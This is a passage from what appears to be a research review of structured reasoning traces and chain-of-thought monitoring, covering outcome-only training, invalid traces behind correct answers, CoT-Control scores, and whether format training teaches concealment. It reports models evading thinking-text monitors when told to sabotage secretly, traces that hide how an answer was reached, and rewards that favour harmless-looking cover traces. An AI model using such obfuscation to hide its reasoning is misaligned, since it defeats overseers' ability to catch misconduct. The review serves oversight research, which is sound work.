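Answers again improved but agreed less with the trace. The calculations also improved slightly here, although according to the paper's summary, outcome-only training degraded the arithmetic. The calculations did get worse, from 66.9% to 61.8%, in a version of the model without reasoning training.

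Rewarding only correct calculations left the agreement between answer and trace at 81.7%, about the same as after fine-tuning. The model mostly improved on what the checker measured, so errors it didn't check for, such as adding when the problem calls for subtraction, could persist.

### Whether outcome-only training always has this effect

Other experiments show that the decline is common but not universal. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B to play chess with no reward for the content of its reasoning. When they had first fine-tuned the model to name the best move immediately, reinforcement learning led it to choose moves that didn't follow from its trace. When they had instead fine-tuned it on whole lines of play, the trace and the move mostly kept agreeing. They call this agreement faithfulness, but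 they measured it by having a judge model compare the trace with the move, which can't show what produced the move.

Reinforcement learning also reduced false statements in their traces, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment it made descriptions of captures less accurate. This difference may be because a model writing freely can leave out claims it tends to get wrong, while one taught to make a fixed set of claims may keep making them after they become inaccurate.

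*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on its trace by cutting the trace short at each point and checking whether the answer's probability changed. After outcome-only training of Qwen2.5-3B, this dependence had fallen on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. It reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the trace ended up mattering little, the model did about as well when trained to answer directly. A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces beforehand increased the dependence, and reinforcement learning then increased it further. Similar fine-tuning didn't keep the claims accurate in the chess experiment, but the accuracy of a trace is separate from how much the answer depends on it.

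Larger models may behave differently. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), GRPO raised a judge model's score for reasoning quality from 0.120 to 0.748 at 14 billion parameters. A measure of whether the reasoning supported the conclusion rose only slightly, from 0.476 to 0.491.

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning even if training didn't make its reasoning worse, and this can also happen in models trained without reinforcement learning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, in which 32% had spurious reasoning. Adding a reward for agreement between the model's responses reduced this to 18%.

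### Checkers in other subjects

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used a formal prover as the checker. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not a reasoning model, wrote its logic steps in JSON or YAML alongside ordinary explanations. Each step listed its premises, a rule and a conclusion. A response scored 1.0 if the answer was right and the prover verified every step, 0.3 if the answer was right but a step failed, 0.1 if the answer was wrong but the format was right, and 0 otherwise.

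On the hard problems, outcome-only training gave 91.3% accuracy, but only 22.0% of responses had both a right answer and a sound argument, up from 9.0% before that training. With the prover's reward, these figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. Another language model judged soundness, partly because the formal steps might not cover everything in the prose. When Chen and colleagues required complete Lean proofs, soundness reached only 33.1%. The lighter structure was easier for a model of this size to produce and more useful to the prover.

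*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applied process rewards to the task of judging how likely a clinical trial's design is to bias its results. Official guidelines specify which questions to answer and how the answers determine the final rating. Qwen2.5-7B answered these questions in order as its written reasoning. Accuracy was 81.5% with outcome-only rewards, 83.1% when the reward also covered the order of the steps, and 87.9% when it covered their content too. With process rewards alone, accuracy was only 40.2%.

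After full training, the final rating followed from the model's own answers in 89.5% of cases. Pronesti and colleagues don't report this figure for outcome-only training, so their results don't show whether that training would have lowered it. A fixed rule scored each step against reference answers from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 405B, so the checker could reward agreement with that model's mistakes.

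A process reward can also score a model's moves without reading its reasoning. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used puzzle-solving programs to score each move this way. Qwen3-4B's success rate was 80.6% on Sudoku, compared with 29.0% for outcome-only training, and 32.6% on Minesweeper, compared with 4.2%. The two methods used different amounts of computation, but the gaps are large. Frequent feedback can improve performance without a structured trace, so better performance alone is a weak reason to require one. In the chess models, adding the process reward hardly changed accuracy and mainly improved the trace.

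### Whether the claims produce the move

A model could learn to write true statements about a position without using them to choose its move. Kim and colleagues tested for this by editing the traces. When they changed which candidate had the highest stated win rate, the model trained with process rewards changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained only on outcomes. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%.

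These results are good evidence that the final move depends on the written numbers. Training had directly rewarded this dependence, since one subtask was to choose the move with the highest stated win rate. But the test doesn't show where the numbers came from. The model could have chosen a move internally and then written a high win rate to match, and editing that number would still change the final move.

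Ordinary chess explanations can be plausible yet reveal little about a model's choice of move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) prompted GPT-4.1-mini to choose moves and explain them in its visible output, then asked other models to guess each move from the explanation. For Llama-3.3-70B, most of the useful information was the name of the move itself. It guessed the move 68% of the time from the full explanation but only 7.3% of the time when all mentions of the move were removed, barely above the 4.7% it achieved from the position alone.

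The chess method also needs a source of correct answers outside the model. Stockfish could supply the correct win rate for every training position, but no comparable program exists for most of what an overseer would want to check, such as a model's reasons for deleting a file. The models in the chess and GSM8K experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and their structured traces were short templates. These experiments did not test whether a much larger model could keep its long, exploratory thinking in such a form and still reason as well.

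## Correct answers with invalid traces in synthetic arithmetic

A chess engine can check whether a model's claims about a position are true, but not whether they follow from one another. Word problems generated by a program allow this stricter test because the program specifies which quantities each step should use. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to measure how often a right answer comes with a valid trace, one whose steps follow from the problem and from each other.

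The experiments used small models trained from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and a design based on the early language model GPT-2. The models wrote a structured trace and then an answer in their visible output, with no separate thinking text. They learned the format from examples, without a mask to enforce it.

### A problem with known dependencies

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. It first draws a random graph with arrows from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. It then describes the graph in English, one sentence for each stated quantity, in random order. One of the problems, reworded here, is about manatees:

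- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, and 39 − 23 leaves 16. This keeps every number between 0 and 22, so the models don't have to multiply long numbers.

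| Name | Quantity | Inputs | Ordinary result | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | ilea per manatee | given | 18 | 18 |
| A | manatees per marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Q | salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 | 21 |
| m | organs per manatee | Q, w | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| z | organs per marsh | A, m | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The last two quantities are not in the problem. The model has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the marsh total is the number of manatees times the organs per manatee. It should ignore the walruses. The solution takes five operations if the given number and the copied one each count as an operation.

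### Three levels of checking

A program can check a trace's syntax and arithmetic without seeing the problem. The syntax check confirms that the trace parses and that the model defined each letter before using it. The arithmetic check would reject 21 × 16 = 15. The third level of checking tests whether each step uses exactly the prescribed inputs, which requires the problem's dependency graph.

Suppose the model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so the line is still 21 + 18 = 16, and the final answer is still 14. The syntax and arithmetic are correct, but the model has added manatees to ilea, and only the dependency check rejects the step.

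One could defend this step, because the problem says the two numbers are equal. The checker compares the quantities a step uses, not their values, so it also rejects some substitutions a mathematician might allow.

The checker is too lenient in another respect, because it doesn't test which operation combines the inputs. If the model added A and m in the last step instead of multiplying them, it would get 21 + 16 = 37, which is also 14 modulo 23. That trace would pass every check and give the right answer, even though adding manatees to organs makes no sense. Puduppully and colleagues give a similar case, in which the trace passed but the answer was wrong. The model had multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

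### Longer problems

The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations, using only correct traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

| Operations | Right answers (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) | Those invalid traces that passed syntax and arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
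| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 63.2 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

On problems of familiar length, a right answer almost always came with a valid trace. At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 right answers had invalid traces. An overseer who had tested the model only on familiar problems would have had no warning of this. The invalid traces appeared even though nothing in training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning.

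None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error, so redoing the calculations would have caught nothing. That check is the easiest to automate and the main one in several of the systems described earlier. A syntax check would have caught 366 of the traces, mostly because they didn't parse. In one published example, the model used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. The other 384 failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs.

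These errors left the answer unchanged for various reasons. In 234 traces, the error still produced the correct value, as in the manatee example. In 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value reached the answer but made no difference, for instance because it cancelled out.

Such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often match by chance, and multiplying by zero always gives zero. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these errors would presumably change the answer, so fewer right answers would come with invalid traces. The problem itself may also justify some of the 234 substitutions. But even if the checker had accepted all 234, the other 516 would still be about 22% of the right answers.

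The size of the gap also depends on how well the model has learned the task. Ye and colleagues, who count a solution as correct only if the whole trace is valid, reported 76.8% accuracy at 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got 39.7%. Even if Ye and colleagues' model had reached the right answer on every remaining problem, 23.2% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. But when Puduppully and colleagues doubled the number of training steps, 29% of right answers at 23 operations still had invalid traces.

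The full checker is useful despite its blind spot. At 23 operations, 94% of the traces it accepted (1,626 of 1,735) had right answers, compared with 32% of those it rejected. An overseer who trusted only accepted traces would discard many right answers but rarely rely on a wrong one.

### What a small model can show

Davis (2024) criticised the original iGSM work in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objecting that its problems are nonsensical and nearly identical in form. Under their arithmetic, if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. He also argued that a small network trained only on such problems isn't a language model, so results from it may not apply to real ones.

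Davis was attacking claims that the models had learned to reason, but his objection also applies to the new negative results. A much larger model might rarely use the wrong inputs in problems of this length. The study is better evidence that a model can reach right answers through invalid traces, even after training on perfect examples, than of how often this happens in current systems.

An invalid trace also doesn't show what the model computed internally. A model that wrote A instead of Q might have computed the number of salivary glands and written the wrong letter, or its computation might not have involved the glands at all. The text would be the same either way, so Puduppully and colleagues make no claim about whether the traces are faithful.

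Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to detect whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to calculate. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time or more overall, but only 40% to 61% of the time on the first wrong quantity in a failed solution. This suggests that many of those mistakes were already present in the model's internal state and weren't slips in writing. The test covered wrong solutions, so it doesn't explain the invalid traces that ended in right answers.

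### Training on the wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. For one model, they paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace of an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10% or more of the sentences in each trace. None of these models produced a trace that passed the checker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

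| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero can turn a whole chain of products into zero. The scores of 16% to 18% on longer problems are therefore close to what a model could get without solving anything.

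The 82% for traces from other problems is less surprising because many of the test problems were short. Nearly half took four or fewer operations, and the model solved almost all of those, but it solved only 30% of the problems with eleven operations. In one problem that took only a couple of operations, the model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then correctly answered that a shark has 11 bones.

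A model with no trace did better, at 87.6%, so the borrowed traces did not appear to help. These models could solve short problems internally, without relying on the trace. On longer problems, the necessary calculations no longer fit into the network's fixed number of layers, and the trace contained nothing useful for the models to work from.

The shuffled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, three times the score without a trace. In one example, the model wrote a jumble of word fragments, letters and numbers, then took the correct values 13 and 22 from it and finished the problem in normal sentences. In another, it took the wrong value from the jumble and answered incorrectly.

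A checker that rejects a whole trace because one passage is unreadable discards useful information. The readable part still contained most of the calculation, and a person could have followed it, but they would have had to trust the numbers taken from the unreadable passage or recalculate them from the problem.

### Short traces and planning

Correct traces in iGSM leave out quantities that the question doesn't need. Models trained on these traces also leave them out, which Ye and colleagues took as evidence that the models plan before they write. Puduppully and colleagues found that this behavior depends heavily on the training examples. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

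The training questions also always asked about the last quantity in the graph. To test whether the usual model had simply learned to calculate toward that quantity, the researchers changed the question and left the rest of the problem alone. If the manatee problem asked only for the number of salivary glands, for example, the model would tend to calculate the organs anyway but would almost never calculate the walruses.

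In problems with many irrelevant sentences, changing the question raised the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary steps from 1.3% to 9.6%. This weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't eliminate it, since about 90% of the traces still fitted the new question. A concise trace can reflect a habit learned in training as well as a judgment about what is relevant.

### Mazes

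Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap in *Beyond Semantics*, which tested models of about 380 million parameters on finding paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The models learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of cells to explore and another of cells it has finished exploring. A checker replayed each step and rejected the trace if, for instance, the model explored a wall. Again, the structured trace was part of the visible output.

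On mazes of familiar difficulty, 87.9% of correct paths came with valid traces. On the hardest mazes this fell to 51.8%, while the share of mazes solved fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

Here, traces from unrelated mazes did help. Models trained on them solved 83.3% of mazes of the kind they had trained on, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 10.0% for models trained on paths alone. They sometimes did much better on unfamiliar mazes too, solving 95.4% of one cave-like type, compared with 62.1%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the maze and arithmetic results differ because the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout in a grid of the same size, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more steps that depend on one another.

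Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths could also make the traces worse, much as it did in the chess experiments. For one model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But validity rose slightly for a model trained on another type of maze.

### Where dependencies come from outside synthetic tasks

The iGSM checker works because the generator that wrote the problem also recorded its dependencies. A similar record exists wherever people have written down a procedure, as in a spreadsheet, a tax form or the guidelines for assessing clinical trials. But software that has the inputs and the full procedure can often calculate the answer itself, so the check tends to be available where an overseer needs it least. For an open-ended task, such as working out why a server failed, nobody has a list of the facts that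 each step should use.

One substitute is to require the model to list, for each step in its visible output, the earlier steps it relied on, as Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) did in *DAG-Math*. They counted a solution as perfect if the answer was right and every step before the answer was used in a later one. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer 52.4% of the time but a perfect solution only 17.0% of the time. With thinking turned on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

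This test would flag the manatee error if the model had already calculated Q, because no later step would use it. But if the model had never mentioned salivary glands, every remaining step would be used and the trace would pass. The test can also reject sound reasoning, such as a second calculation that confirms a result but isn't used again. A program can check whether the declared steps connect, but it has no independent record of what those steps should have been.

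Another model can also infer the dependencies. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to split 1,260 free-form traces into small steps and label the links between them. The traces came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. On links that people had labelled by hand, the best labelling model scored only 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one. A checker that rejected a trace for any error, as the iGSM one does, would therefore reject many traces for mistakes unconnected to the answer. Judging a long trace fairly requires identifying the steps the answer depends on, which for free-form reasoning still means relying on another model's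 estimate.

These links also describe only how the text reads. The researchers compared them with a measure of how much hiding one step changed the model's predictions for a later one. That measure identified the links hardly better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. Even an accurate map of the written argument may therefore differ from how the steps influenced one another inside the model.

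## Format rules inside a reasoning model's own thinking

Nearly all the structured traces discussed so far were in a model's visible output, except those of the chess models, which were fine-tuned to think in set phrases. An overseer who wants checkable steps from a general-purpose reasoning model would need it to follow format rules in its thinking text, and until recently most reasoning models couldn't do that on request. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere saw this as good news, because a model that can't adjust its thinking to follow an instruction may also be unable to adjust it to mislead a monitor.

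### Rules for the thinking text

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT-Control, a set of tests for how much control reasoning models have over their thinking. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a software bug, with one rule about the thinking text. Some rules forbid something, such as using the word "chromosome" while solving a genetics problem. Others require an addition, such as a given word after every sentence, or a change of style, such as writing only in lower case. The score is the percentage of traces that obey the rule.

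Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed rules like the one about "chromosome" in its thinking 5% of the time. In an earlier summary, the same researchers reported 2.7% compliance in its thinking and 61.9% in its final output. They tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Models often wrote in their thinking that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it.

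CoT-Control has no rule that requires JSON. ReasonIF, a similar set of tests by Kwon and colleagues, has one, but it requires very little structure. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) prepared examples of thinking text that obeyed it by putting all the prose into a single "reasoning" field, as in the second version of Maya's problem. Neither set of tests requires a model to think in typed steps that a program could check, so they show whether models can follow simple rules while thinking, but not how a useful schema would affect the thinking.

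### Size, length and further training

In two families of open-weight models, the larger models followed the rules somewhat more often, though the gain levelled off. Compliance fell when models thought for longer or worked on harder problems. It also fell during reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost more than nine-tenths of its score while training on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring their thinking raised compliance slightly.

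*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) traced many of the failures to the first word. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B start their thinking with "Okay" with a probability of more than 99%, and a rule in the prompt barely lowers it. For four rules that apply from the first letter, such as writing in capitals or numbering every sentence, about 98% of the traces that broke the rule did so at the first word. A rule requiring JSON would probably fail at the same point, because a JSON object has to begin with a brace.

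A low score for following format rules, such as writing in capitals, is weak evidence that a model can't conceal things in its reasoning, because it can leave out an incriminating detail without changing how the reasoning begins.

The scores have also risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared three models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The range was fixed because longer traces are harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule in 1.7% of traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase was consistent across all eight types of rule. These figures are not directly comparable with the March scores, which covered traces of every length.

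One rule required the models to think about anything except the question, which was about an official known as the "masked man on the white horse". The two older models discussed the rule and then the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still gave the right answer. Its trace obeyed the rule and contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

Astra's control over its thinking increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's had decreased, so the March results don't show that further training generally makes thinking harder to control. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's increase. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the thinking text, and it found that control rose together with the ability to answer without written reasoning.

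### Why a required format may conflict with oversight

OpenAI welcomes the finding that models have little control over their own thinking, because a model needs that control to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But a model also needs it to follow a schema. A model that could think in typed steps whenever a developer asked would have far more control than the models that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested. Training for that skill might make the trace easier to parse but less trustworthy.

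How serious this is depends partly on how the developer imposes the format. Constrained decoding could in principle force a schema onto the thinking of a model that has almost no control over its thinking, though commercial services don't use constrained decoding on that part of the output. Prompting works only if the model already has enough control to follow the format, and training it to comply would increase that control.

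It is also unclear whether models that are better at controlling the layout of their thinking are better at concealing its content. Some results for GPT-6 Astra are worrying. A monitor that read only the thinking text judged Astra's behaviour less accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. Astra also evaded such monitors more often when OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage secretly. But when it needed to reason through a task, Astra didn't seem able to hide that reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

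Greater control may not have caused the drop. OpenAI attributes most of it to shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. Astra also differs from Sol in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of control.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight rules and six tests of monitorability. Models that were good at following one addition or style rule tended to be good at following the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order.) The correlation between the two suppression rules was 0.74. The correlation between suppression rules and the other rules averaged −0.29, so a model that can write in a required style can't necessarily leave things out.

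The difference was clearest when a monitor had to work out which physics theorems a model had used. Compliance with the addition and style rules correlated positively with monitorability (0.29 to 0.74), while compliance with the suppression rules correlated negatively (−0.55 and −0.37). The addition and style rules included numbering every sentence, which is the closest of the eight rules to a structured trace. If these correlations were causal, a developer could safely teach numbered steps and would only need to worry about teaching omission.

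But it is a weak basis for such a policy. The other tests gave mixed results, and on one about moral judgments, all eight rules correlated positively with monitorability. There were only twelve models, and most scored near the maximum on the physics test, so small errors could change their order. Van Deventer and colleagues call the results descriptive and don't claim that either kind of control makes a trace easier or harder to monitor.

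### Whether learning a format teaches concealment

Training experiments can test this more directly than comparisons between finished models. Nishimura-Gasparian, working with the evaluation group METR, fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models to follow the ReasonIF rules in their thinking. The researchers edited each model's ordinary thinking text to fit a rule. The rules required a JSON wrapper, capitals, another language, a closing disclaimer, a word limit or no commas.

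Training on only 240 examples of simple rules for the thinking text raised average compliance on CoT-Control from 2.9% to 8.8%. Both sets of tests include the rule about capitals, but excluding it reduced the gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0. The training also transferred, to some extent, to rules that forbid certain words. These rules showed some of the largest improvements, although none of the training examples had taught the models to avoid particular words.

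This shouldn't be attributed to the JSON rule, because the researchers trained on all six rules together, and removing commas or shortening the text already involves leaving things out. A model trained only on JSON might not have become any better at avoiding words. Nishimura-Gasparian also didn't test whether the fine-tuned models were harder to monitor, and a model that obeys 8.8% of simple rules still has little control. The result matters mainly because it took so little training, which suggests that the models already had the ability.

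Obeying a format rule can also displace the reasoning. One rule required the models to put "meow" between words. A fine-tuned model followed the rule where the original had failed, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning. A rule-checker would still have preferred that trace to the original model's, which was more useful.

The closest test of whether changing a trace's form can reduce what it reveals found an effect. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on restyled reasoning, without any instruction to hide, lowered its monitorability score from 0.94 to 0.68. Prompts asking for disclosure partly restored the score, which is the share of misbehaving traces that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share of innocent traces that it cleared.

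A schema might do better than a change of style because it can require information that a restyled trace would leave out. A developer could require a field listing any advice in the prompt that affected the answer, which would work somewhat like prompting the model to disclose it. But "none" would be a valid entry even when it was false. A program could check whether the prompt contained a suggested answer, but not whether the suggestion had influenced the model.

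### Rewarding form, truth or a harmless appearance

A developer who trains a model to think in a fixed format has to reward something about its thinking text, and the choice affects what the model learns. The developer can reward form, when the thinking parses; truth, when a checker confirms its claims, as in the chess experiments; or looking harmless, when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the thinking.

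Suppose the teacher wrongly tells Maya that the answer is 77, and the model uses that number. The table shows three traces the model might write, with invented rewards of up to 1 point. The truth reward checks only arithmetic and is zero if the steps are missing. The monitor flags a trace if it states that the answer was copied.

| Trace | Form | Truth | Looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher says 77, so I'll answer 77." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
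| Typed steps: 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 17 = 77 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Typed steps: 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 + 17 = 77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three traces end in the same wrong answer, taken from the teacher. Only the first would show an overseer where the answer came from, and it gets nothing from any of the three rewards. The truth reward penalises the false subtraction but gives full marks to the addition, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong operation. An outcome-only reward would be 0 for all three, so it would not favour a disguised trace over an honest one. If the teacher had been right, an outcome-only reward would have been the same for an honest admission as for a set of correct steps.

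The reward for looking harmless is the most dangerous because it directly favours leaving out evidence of misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that penalising bad reasoning could leave the misconduct in place while the trace looked harmless. A reward for format is the same whether a field contains a confession or a cover story, so it gives the model no direct reason to conceal anything. It can still do harm indirectly, by increasing the model's control over its thinking or by imposing a template that has no place for an informal admission.

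OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Read literally, this rules out all three rewards, including the one for valid JSON. It still allows a schema for the visible answer, or a prompt asking the model to think in steps. The policy is sensible while nobody knows which kinds of pressure are safe, but it prevents OpenAI from using the method that made the chess models' claims more accurate.

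A company can also break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report on one such case. The reviewer, who had seen an early draft, praised OpenAI for publishing the report and argued that AI companies should have outsiders check their evidence on risks like this one. Leaving the thinking text alone does not fully protect it either. Drori and others (2025), cited by Van Deventer and colleagues, found that rewards applied only to the output can make the chain of thought less informative. A developer who trains a model to produce well-formed answers should check whether its thinking has changed too.

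### Faithfulness with and without prescribed steps

Few experiments have measured faithfulness both with and without a required format. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did so in November to check their new measure. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so the results concern reasoning in the visible output. In most of their experiments, the prompt required numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. For the check, they prescribed no format for the model's solutions to competition maths problems.

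Their measure compares what a step appears to rest on with what the model used to predict it. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first reads the trace and picks out the earlier steps that each step logically needs. The researchers then hide parts of the trace and measure how much the model's predictions for that step change. If D₂ is the change due to the steps it needs, and D₁ is the further change due to the rest of the earlier text, then

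unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

In Maya's problem, the step "43 are left" depends on the earlier step that found 60 pens. Suppose the trace also contains a remark about the colour of the pens, which has no logical bearing on "43 are left". If showing the model the step about 60 changes its predictions by 0.8, and adding the remark changes them by another 0.2, the unfaithfulness of "43 are left" is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%, the share of the change that comes from irrelevant text.

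The table gives average unfaithfulness in percent. For the last row, Liu and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and told it not to mention this in its reasoning.

| Part of the trace | Prescribed steps | No prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Final answer | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Final answer, after a hidden hint | 5.0 | 18.5 |

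By this measure, the structured traces were about 10 points more faithful. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether their other conclusions held without a format, and found that those conclusions did. They didn't design the experiment to test whether the format caused the difference in faithfulness, and they don't claim that it did.

There are other possible explanations. The two columns cover different sets of questions, because the researchers kept only those they could score in every condition they were comparing. With prescribed steps, the model divided its own reasoning, whereas DeepSeek divided the prose afterwards, and different divisions would give different scores. The low scores for the final answer may come partly from the template, whose last step has a "result" field just before the answer, so the answer can be little more than a copy of that field.

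The choice of questions seems to matter a good deal. In another test, the researchers told the model that an expert considered its answer wrong, and kept only the questions where it then changed its answer. On those questions, unfaithfulness before the hint was 25.7% with prescribed steps and 26.0% without, so the gap almost disappeared. A different model identified the logical links for the first figure, but changing that model moved the score by less than two points on the full set of maths traces. Both figures have a margin of error of several points because few questions met the condition.

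The same test is a reason for caution about treating a lower unfaithfulness score as better for oversight. The hint changed the answer every time, and the model had instructions not to mention it. Without prescribed steps, unfaithfulness rose from 26.0% to 38.1%, a clear sign that something had disturbed the reasoning. With prescribed steps, it rose only from 25.7% to 26.0%, although Liu and colleagues report an increase on formatted traces when DeepSeek identified the links. The format may have kept the reasoning more orderly or hidden the disturbance from the measure.

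Neither this measure nor CoT-Control shows whether structure would help a monitor catch misconduct. None of the experiments described so far compared how much the same monitor caught in structured and free-form traces of the same behaviour. Such a test would need tasks in which the model sometimes misbehaves, formats assigned at random, and a monitor that isn't told which traces are bad. It would have to count false alarms as well as detections, and cover both a reasoning model's thinking text and its visible output.

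The test would also have to account for length. OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when models write longer traces, and Lee and colleagues found that visible outputs usually got shorter when they had to fit a format. If a schema also shortened the thinking, a monitor could catch less even though every remaining step was easier to read.

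## Computation that leaves no readable trace

When a schema leaves less room for written reasoning, a model may reason less, or it may reason as much but where an overseer can't read it. The claim that structure "pushes computation out of view" can mean that the reasoning moves into hidden thinking text, into a field whose label misdescribes it, or entirely into the network's activations. An overseer with the right access can still read the first two because they are written text, but reasoning done only in the activations is much harder to find or rule out.

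### Into the thinking text

A reasoning model that must return only an answer in JSON can still solve the problem in its thinking, which constrained decoding usually leaves free. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), for example, starts masking the visible output only at the marker that closes the thinking. For models that have to open the thinking block themselves, the mask accepts either the opening marker or the start of an answer as the first token. The model can then think first or answer directly, and someone who receives only the answer can't tell which it did.

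If the schema moves work into the model's thinking, the model will think more. Lee and colleagues found that models thought about as much with a format as without one, so the schema doesn't seem to have moved much work. But a more demanding output can lengthen the thinking. When Amonkar and colleagues hid the numbers in a problem, Qwen thought for 54% longer. Customers of a closed model could check whether a schema lengthens the thinking without reading it, by comparing the number of hidden reasoning tokens with and without the schema, at least where the provider bills for those tokens.

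### Into a mislabelled field

Ray points out that a small model may need to write down partial results, and that a rigid schema can push them into strings or arrays designed for other software. Suppose the schema for Maya's problem has a "unit" string followed by an integer answer. The model could write:

```json
{"unit": "5*12=60, 60-17=43 pens", "answer": 43}
```

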